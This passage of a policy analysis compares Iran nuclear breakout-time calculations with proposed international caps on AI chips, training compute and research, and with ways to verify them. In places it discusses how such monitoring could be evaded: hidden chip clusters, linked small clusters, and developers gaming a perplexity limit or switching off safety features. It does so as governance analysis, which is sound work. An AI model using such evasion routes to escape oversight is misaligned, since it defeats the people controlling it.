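| 2015 limits, 2025 machines | About 6,100 SWU a year | Just over 3 months | Just under 2 months | 4 to 5 months |
| No machines and no uranium, 2025 machines | About 6,100 SWU a year | About 5 months | Just under 2 months | 6 to 7 months |

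The last row is the strictest deal possible on these two quantities, and it gives about half the time of the 2015 deal.

Better machines shorten the first stage more than faster installation does. On the same assumptions, installing six cascades of IR-1s a month would cut it from 6.6 months to 5.4. Installing two cascades a month of the new machines would cut it to about 4.5, and making both changes would cut it to 3.3.

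The author calls the calculations "cartoonish", and they contain two small errors. The model treats 300 kg of gas as 300 kg of uranium, when it contains 203 kg, and its 25 kg of weapons-grade material is slightly less than one significant quantity. Correcting both adds about half a month to the 2025 case and a month and a half to the 2015 one, which widens the gap between them.

The installation rate is a more serious uncertainty. Iran may have reached six cascades a month in 2025 by drawing on machines it had already built, and the strikes have since damaged its factories. If Iran started from nothing and could install only two cascades of the new machines a month, the method gives roughly nine to eleven months, close to the 2015 figure. The post makes the same point in general terms and suggests that a deal could require Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges under verification. On these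 numbers, that requirement could add several months, more than lowering the 2015 limits to zero would.

### Why uranium can leave and know-how cannot

Limits on stockpile size and enrichment level lengthen breakout time by increasing the enrichment work that remains, up to a maximum of roughly 5,400 SWU when starting from natural uranium. Iran's gains since 2018 are mostly in how fast it can do that work.

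A state can give up uranium and prove it, as Iran did with most of its stock before the deal took effect. Installed centrifuges are nearly as easy to remove. But thousands of people share the knowledge of how to balance an IR-6, run it in a full cascade and install a thousand machines a month, and the drawings and test records that support it are easy to copy. Iran could not give up this knowledge even if it wanted to, and inspectors could not confirm that it was gone. Killing scientists and bombing workshops slows a programme, but Iran resumed its work after both.

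The deal's limits on testing advanced centrifuges worked by keeping Iran from gaining experience with them, so restoring the limits now would not undo what Iran has learned. A new deal can still restrict the supply of machines by controlling rotor materials, factories and spare parts, but this depends on the monitoring that lapsed in 2021. Sharp and Swanson therefore argue that a 2026 deal needs new and detailed inspection procedures, whatever its terms on enrichment and stockpiles.

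### Whether the design failed or the politics did

The Arms Control Association argues that the deal was effective and verifiable, and that Trump left it despite Iran's compliance and without a workable alternative. Acton credits the precision of the deal, whose 159 pages cover the limits, their verification and Iran's benefits. The order of events supports both views, since Iran broke no uranium limit until more than a year after the United States left, and none of the limits it broke had expired.

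Critics had argued since 2015 that the deal's terms were too weak and too short. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) called the deal fundamentally flawed and called for a treaty with no preset end dates. *Iran's Nuclear Humpty Dumpty* (Phillips and Brookes, 2021), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that only a permanent and more restrictive deal was worth negotiating. An essay on Michael Oren's website, by a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, calls the deal's solutions "partial and temporary".

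The deal's critics were right that the one-year breakout time would not have lasted, since it would have fallen to about four months by January 2029. Without the deal, it fell to a week or two by 2024. Letting the limits expire on schedule would therefore have led to a milder version of the same problem several years later, with inspectors still in the country. The shrinking breakout time was a good reason to want a longer deal, but not to end this one in its third year.

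A better criticism is that the deal was easy to leave. It was a political commitment that a president could abandon alone, and snapback protected only the other parties against violations by Iran. Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, as it had said from the start it would if sanctions returned, so one party's exit led to the collapse of every limit. A treaty would have made withdrawal harder to justify but would hardly have ruled it out, since Trump also took the United States out of two ratified arms-control treaties, on intermediate-range missiles and on observation flights. The 2015 deal probably could not have won the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

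*The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* (Stanford CDDRL, 2026) takes a middle view, which the arithmetic mostly supports. The deal gave the other governments about three and a half years with a breakout time of seven to twelve months. Its limits also slowed the collapse, since Iran needed most of a year after its first breach to rebuild a stockpile large enough for one bomb.

An essay published on Middle East Transparent argues that the negotiators overlooked stability. It proposes a ten-year deal that Iran could renew, with sanctions relief lasting only as long as the limits. Relief would become permanent once the IAEA had concluded that the whole programme was peaceful. This would address the problem of the limits expiring, because Iran would lose money whenever it let them lapse. It would not have helped in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions even though Iran was keeping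 to the limits.

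## Proposals to cap AI chips, clusters and training runs together

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The size of a training run is the total computing power, or compute, it uses, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so a run of 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations.

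Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns, mostly from text. In post-training, developers adapt it, for example to follow instructions or solve scientific problems. Running the finished model is called inference.

Nvidia's H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. Analysts express the speed of other chips in H100-equivalents. Developers connect thousands of chips into clusters. Each chip in a cluster spends part of its time waiting for data, so analysts often assume that it runs at about half its top speed.

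Outsiders can in principle count chips and estimate FLOP. Several proposals would cap both, and some would also limit research or existing models.

### Matching the units

Multiplying a centrifuge's capacity in SWU a year by its running time gives the separative work it has done, just as multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the FLOP it has contributed to a training run. The other units match less exactly.

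| Uranium | AI | What the two have in common | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Chip | The machine that does the work | Inferred from the definitions |
| SWU a year | H100-equivalents | Capacity, adjusted for the model of machine | Inferred from the definitions |
| Accumulated separative work | Training FLOP | Total work done | Inferred from the definitions |
| Enriched stock | Model weights | The stored result of past work | Inferred from the definitions |
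| Declared site | Registered data centre | The place where inspectors count machines | Published, by Scher and colleagues |
| Centrifuge research | Research on chips and algorithms | Gains that make a cap on today's machines less effective | Published in part, by Scher and colleagues |

The published pairings of nuclear precedents with AI limits come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. The treaty would make states declare their chip clusters, and the paper cites the IAEA's monitoring of 700 or more nuclear facilities as a precedent. For limits on AI research, it cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made much nuclear information secret by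 default. The Iran deal's limits on testing centrifuges are a closer match.

The proposed cap on training runs follows a different nuclear precedent, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Separative work is a better match for FLOP, because both build up with machines and time, whereas a test is a single event. The nuclear comparisons also fail in other ways, most obviously because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

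### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft dates from November 2025 and combines several limits:

| What the draft limits | Number or rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs | None above 10^24 FLOP |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
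| Runs below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | None above 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips outside monitored sites | At most 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster |
| Chip production | Monitoring from fabrication onwards; an optional ceiling on yearly output |
| Research | Controls or bans on work that would make general AI more capable, cheaper to train or harder to monitor |

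The 10^24 limit is slightly below the compute used to train some models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose numbers that looked safe given the record of existing models. The American negotiators of the Iran deal worked backwards from the response time they wanted, and negotiators of a compute cap could try the same.

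The draft sets a separate limit for the existing stock of models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The coalition could not recall published weights, so the draft restricts how much more anyone may train these models. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the permitted 10^23 FLOP would add only 2 percent to the total.

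Other provisions resemble the Iran deal's rules on centrifuges. States would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit and move it to a monitored site, and would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. This is stricter than the Iran deal, which let Iran store its spare centrifuges. The ceiling on chip production would stop a state from building up factories that could quickly supply a breakout, much as the Iran deal restricted the manufacture of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges.

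### How the limits depend on one another

The limit of 16 chips matters because it makes the cap on training runs hard to reach in secret. At 50 percent use, 16 H100s do:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP a second

At that rate 10^22 FLOP takes 1.26 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about four years. Larger clusters are much faster:

| H100s in the cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
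|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4.8 months | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 7.7 months |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips (7.3 days and two years) because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so developers could not fit more operations under the cap by using less precise numbers. Analysts of Iran's programme had a similar problem with SWU figures, because some counted kilograms of gas and others kilograms of uranium.

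The table also shows that a cluster of 16 chips needs only about five months to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of existing models, or two and a half months with 8-bit numbers. The cluster limit therefore does much more to prevent the training of large new models than the improvement of old ones. Scher and colleagues accept that people could pass the 10^22 threshold on undeclared chips, and they suggest that the coalition might have to lower the cluster limit to 8.

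A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If inspectors could reliably find only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, a hidden cluster just below that size could finish a 10^24 run in a little over three weeks. The four-year figure depends on sales records, whistleblowers and police work as well as the treaty's limit.

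Someone could also try to link several small clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips in different buildings would take about five months to perform 10^24 FLOP if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast connections or work together on a task. It also caps a cluster's total memory. Its restriction on research into training across scattered sites protects the chip limit, since better methods would make scattered chips more useful.

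Research matters even more for the FLOP thresholds. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a run of 10^24 FLOP today, and anyone with 16 chips could do it in two weeks without reporting it. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

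Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, draws the same conclusion about a cap on training compute alone. Even a cap below the size of current runs would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Limiting research alone would also fail, because developers could use existing algorithms in larger runs.

The research limit is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. Inspectors can count chips in a hall or check for banned 164-machine cascades, but research leaves them less to inspect, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and checks on where researchers work. Scher and colleagues argue that this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But thousands of people also shared Iran's know-how, which survived even bombing. The MIRI draft would have to prevent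 new knowledge from forming, as the Iran deal's limits on tests did for a few years.

Scher and colleagues think their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

### A treaty with one main limit

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), relies much more on a single limit. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21. States would report where they kept large concentrations of advanced chips and how many they had, but the draft does not limit the number of chips.

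That leaves much less time to react. A state that had declared 100,000 H100s and met its obligations could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, so inspectors would have to notice the forbidden run almost as soon as it began. The draft partly accounts for this by requiring states to test emergency plans for stopping a run before or immediately after it exceeds the limit.

It also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers but gives no rule for converting other formats. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the parties would have to agree on a conversion before they could apply the cap.

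Miotti, expecting algorithms to improve, provides for a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds. The conference could lower them, but only after an improvement had spread. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need approval from the coalition's council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. The Iran deal's Joint Commission could interpret the limits but had no comparable power to tighten them.

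### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published a different approach in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* recommends a course called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the means as slower research, more transparency from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

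Plan A, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, would put nearly all chips under audit while letting their number grow. The United States and China would audit each other's data centres, called white sites, and auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in white sites, and China could be similarly confident about American chips.

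The remaining 1.5 percent would be far more than the MIRI draft allows. A country with a million H100-equivalents could hide 15,000, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. Such audits could not enforce a cap that low. They are better suited to ensuring that no hidden project comes close to the size of the declared ones.

Consumer hardware could be a second gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a large rise in consumer hardware production might let one actor quietly gather the equivalent of 5 to 10 percent of all 2026 consumer hardware. If production were on track to reach about twice current levels, Plan A suggests that governments could cap it and let companies trade allowances, redesign the chips so they could not train AI, or do both.

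The largest objection is that the audited chips would keep accumulating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra chips might help researchers make AI safer. But if the agreement broke down in 2040, developers would resume software research with about 10,000 times as much compute as when they paused, and progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. The Iran deal avoided this problem by limiting the number of centrifuges as well as research on better ones.

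A hard cap on compute alone also has critics. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a well-run ten-year Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future. It gives a uniform slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps a much lower chance, partly because a crude cap makes no exception for safety research. These estimates are personal judgements, but the point about safety research applies to any limit that counts chips regardless of how they are used.

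### The US cap on chip exports by country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It used total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, so the cap worked like a limit on SWU and not like a count of centrifuges. An H100 scores 15,824. Most countries had an allowance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027:

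790,000,000 / 15,824 = about 49,900 H100s

Eighteen close allies had no cap, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year for each buyer, did not count towards a country's allowance. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States. Data-centre operators that met security standards could apply for a separate, much larger allowance of up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years.

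The rule also required a licence to export the weights produced by training a closed model with 10^26 FLOP or more. The uranium equivalent would be restricting the sale of both centrifuges and enriched material.

The rule's purpose was to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries, so it did not limit training runs. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 50 percent utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days. A country at its cap could therefore have trained a model large enough for the rule to control its weights.

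The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies were due to start complying. The US had also left the Iran deal after a change of president.

| Proposal | Training | Chips | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval from 10^22, separate cap of 10^23 for existing models | At most 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored cluster | Controls and bans |
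| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation from 10^21 | Declaration of large concentrations | Yearly review of thresholds to reflect new algorithms |
| Plan A | Audits of activity in data centres | About 98.5 percent at audited sites, with total numbers growing | Pause in software progress from about 2030 |
| Diffusion Rule | Licences for exporting the weights of closed models above 10^26 FLOP | About 50,000 H100-equivalents for most countries | No limit |

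### What a six-week delay in pretraining achieves

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave an example of restricting one input. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

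In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay's length. The company's staff can still improve algorithms, run experiments and post-train existing models, so much of the progress that a new pretrained model would have brought arrives anyway or comes quickly afterwards.

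The AI Futures Project has made similar estimates for other measures. The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

| Measure | Estimated median delay | Event delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
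| The same wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Cap of 15 percent on the compute used for research into AI capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-improvement by AI |

These are outputs of one group's model, with wide ranges around the medians, and the last row is a rough estimate. The group also favours a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining pause is slightly too low. That figure also measures only time, while Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment, which could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. But the ranking is plausible, because a pause in one activity causes little delay when a developer can move people and chips to another, and a cap on all capabilities research leaves fewer places to move them.

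### The case for several limits at once

A proposal from OpenAI has a similar gap. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, with lower scores for better models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls the underlying measure an excellent research tool, but the measure does not capture the effects of post-training, when models learn to write code and solve science problems.

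*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human researchers. A perplexity limit would also let unused improvements in algorithms accumulate, which rivals could steal or a company that broke the limit could use to catch up quickly. The Iran deal's stockpile cap prevented a similar build-up of low-enriched uranium.

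Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers could game the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it was. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Iran would have had a similar incentive to game the planned tests of centrifuge output. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, preferably with a second one on improvements to pretraining algorithms.

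Nearly every slowdown leaves something unused that developers could exploit later. A cap on research compute leaves chips that a company could switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models that it could suddenly start using. Combining limits reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining a compute cap with a waiting period, politics aside, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait keeps working over the longer term.

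Extra limits do not always add much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. The result depends on a ceiling on how long any capability may be delayed, and on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Still, it is a reason to ask what each new limit would add before taking on the work of verifying it.

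Some of that burden is shared, because one kind of monitoring can support several limits. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any limit on research needs this, even a waiting period with no rules about compute, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A hidden enrichment plant would have let Iran evade the deal's limits in the same way.

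## A breakout time for AI

The draft AI treaties mostly base their thresholds on existing models. To work back from a chosen warning time instead, as the American negotiators did with Iran, governments would need to know which capability is dangerous, how far the permitted models are from it, and how fast a violator could close the gap. For uranium, the IAEA's significant quantity defined the dangerous amount, and the negotiators could calculate the other two from separative work formulas and the output of Iran's centrifuges.

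### Working back from two to three years

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before an expected summit between the American and Chinese presidents, openly copies the Iran deal's method. It recommends that governments set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to get from there to dangerous capability. It defines dangerous AI as able to improve itself without human help (full recursive self-improvement), carry out attacks with biological weapons, or both. Its author thinks limits should be based on this breakout time, rather than on a freeze at today's frontier or a fixed cap on chips or training runs.

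The real aim is a breakout time of one year, which the author considers enough for slow institutions to react. The extra time is a margin for error, because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. If a three-year estimate were too long by a factor of three, there would still be a year to respond, but the same error in a one-year estimate would leave only four months, which is too little.

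The author also believes that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze would fall short of the target. One remedy is to delete the strongest models, at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion would also set back rivals, since many of them train on the outputs of leading models. But it could not set anyone back further than the best model with published weights, which the author puts six to eight months behind. At the same pace, full self-improvement would then be 18 to 32 months away, which does not reliably reach the target.

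The other way to lengthen the breakout time is to allow fewer chips. The author suggests that a pause allowing GPT-6 and N chips might have the same breakout time as one allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips.

The limits would also change during the pause. If someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20 percent more efficient, the overseeing authority might order the deletion of the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released a model above the permitted level, the authority would cut the number of chips anyone could hold. A state that expected its allowance to shrink without its consent might hesitate to sign.

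### How many chips a stronger model costs

The figures N and 2N are only an illustration. In the Iran deal, the exchange rate between enriched uranium and centrifuges followed from physics and the output of an IR-1. For AI the rate depends on how much extra chips speed up research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. The chips a state could keep would then be:

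share of today's chips = (time to danger with today's chips / target time)²

| Time to danger with today's chips | Chips allowed for a 24-month breakout | Chips allowed for a 36-month breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25 percent | 11 percent |
| 18 months | 56 percent | 25 percent |
| 24 months | 100 percent | 44 percent |

On the same assumption, doubling the chips makes progress 1.41 times as fast. The proposed trade would balance only if Fable 5.0 were 1.41 times as far from danger as GPT-6 with the same number of chips, for example 34 months away instead of 24.

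The table's limits depend heavily on this assumption. If progress were proportional to compute, a state 12 months from danger could keep half its chips under a 24-month target, twice as many as the table allows.

### How long a pause could last

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of two rival countries that agree to pause AI development for 36 months. It works as follows:

1. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. At first diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress.
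2. If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks. With a constant pace of research, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u, where u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. If u is 4, the multiplier is 2.0, so a six-month lead lasts about 12 months.
3. Both countries pause, which freezes the gap. Their compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that secretly resumes work later in the pause catches up sooner.
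4. The leader responds to cheating by restarting its own programme. Its response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart.
5. Each country compares what it would gain by cheating with what it would gain by keeping the pause. Monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but a shorter window requires more of it.
6. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause.

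The last two steps determine the shortest workable window. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond, 2.5 if both pause, and 1.0 if both race. With m findings a month from monitoring and a window of w months, inspectors miss a cheater with probability e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if:

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

That requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, and each unit of m reduces that gain by 27, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9 months.

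| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

The window falls below the minimum at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, where the calculation stops because the follower could no longer catch up before the pause was due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not start. It also could not start at the original cost if the follower had as much compute as the leader, because the follower, though six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

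Gan chose or borrowed these inputs rather than measuring them. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values the two countries place on survival and strategic control. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones that the simulation produces, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The dates therefore can't be used to set the length of a treaty.

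The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it follows from compute growing while capability stays fixed. The cap on IR-1 centrifuges was meant to prevent the same problem in Iran while the cap lasted. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time would stay constant if the follower's compute stopped growing. A pause that lets chips accumulate would need either steadily better monitoring or an end date.

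Gan's condition is also weaker than the one the Iran negotiators wanted, because it only makes cheating unattractive. At the lowest level of monitoring that does so, inspectors would have about a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Raising that to 90 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

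### Progress that speeds itself up

Enriching uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment, so with a fixed number of centrifuges, each quarter of the separative work for a bomb takes the same time. AI models, however, help build their successors, so the last stage of developing a dangerous model should go faster than the first.

Gan's model quantifies this. Its capability scale runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the model assumes research becomes ten times as productive over that range. The times below come from its equations for progress at full speed.

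| Part of the scale | Compute fixed | Compute doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 15.4 months | 11.0 months |
| Second quarter | 8.7 months | 4.1 months |
| Third quarter | 4.9 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourth quarter | 2.7 months | 1.0 month |
| Total | 31.7 months | 18.0 months |

If negotiators allowed models up to the middle of this scale and froze compute, a violator would need 7.6 months to reach the top. If they misjudged the permitted models, which were actually three-quarters of the way up, it would need only 2.7 months. This is why the September proposal calls for a low limit and a wide margin.

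Enrichment levels are a misleading measure of progress because most of the work comes early, but calculating separative work corrects for this exactly. No equivalent formula converts an AI model's test scores into the work still to be done.

### Steps that might take hours

Some dangerous steps in AI may happen too quickly to give any warning. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that a specific but important change could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds. He adds that the most dangerous activities might take months or more, and that "we just don't know yet". One thing he considers hard to verify is whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

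His point affects where negotiators should set the limits. If a permitted model already had a dangerous ability and only safeguards prevented its use, breakout time would be the time needed to remove the safeguards, however few chips the violator had. Limits on chips and training can delay a breakout only while the ability does not yet exist. The closest parallel in Iran was its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which was about six days of enrichment away from weapons grade.

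Unreleased models cause a related problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an observer who says that companies' internal models are more powerful than the public ones. A breakout time estimated from public models would therefore be too long, much as one estimated from declared uranium would be if Iran had a hidden stock.

### What could calibrate the number

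The fullest evidence about speed comes from Anthropic, where staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worked for eleven weeks in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

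If AI research moves at 1.3 times its old pace, progress that used to take 36 months would take 28. At twice the pace it would take 18 months, and at three times the pace, 12. This range is not much wider, proportionally, than the one in the Iran talks, where competing estimates of an IR-1 centrifuge's output gave breakout times from 8 to 16 months. But the IR-1's output stayed roughly constant, while the pace of AI research is probably still rising.

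METR mainly measured benchmark scores, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The gap arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An inspector would calculate quite different breakout times from the two figures.

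An acceleration in AI progress may compound if AI itself is causing it, but may not if it comes from a new technique, so its cause matters as well as its size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through problems differently from earlier models.

Analysts also use "speed-up" to mean different things. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have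 sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to ten. A treaty that mistook a tenfold speed-up of researchers for a tenfold speed-up of progress would overstate the speed-up in progress by a factor of five.

Direct measurements of researchers' productivity are weaker still. In February 2026, METR reported that its experiment on developers' productivity had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI (METR, 2026). Its later survey of AI use (METR, 2026) asked separately about gains in speed and value, since faster work is not always more valuable. Kwa (2026) estimated from an eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive, but colleagues at METR disagreed with the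 modelling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace human coders.

Forecasts have not done much better. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's findings that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent. Negotiators who had used that model to set limits in August would have had to revise them by November.

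The dangerous level is also in dispute. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In November the company said it might be about to reach that threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These disagreements concerned a single company, which was cooperative and had written the thresholds itself.

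Outsiders could work out the IR-1's output because the IAEA published years of data on Iran's plant. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did this because the information could help other developers move faster. A treaty body would need the same kind of evidence from every major developer and would have to keep it from rivals who were also parties to the treaty.

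An estimate of AI breakout time would also need a different measurement. METR studied a leading company with abundant compute and its own best models, whereas breakout time depends on how fast a violator could work with permitted models and a limited number of chips. Researchers could test this by giving comparable teams the same research problems with older or newer models and different amounts of compute. That would provide the exchange rate the September proposal lacks, and it might avoid the trouble METR had, because nobody would have to work without AI. The experiment could not include models stronger than today's, so estimates for the last and fastest stretch would still be extrapolations.

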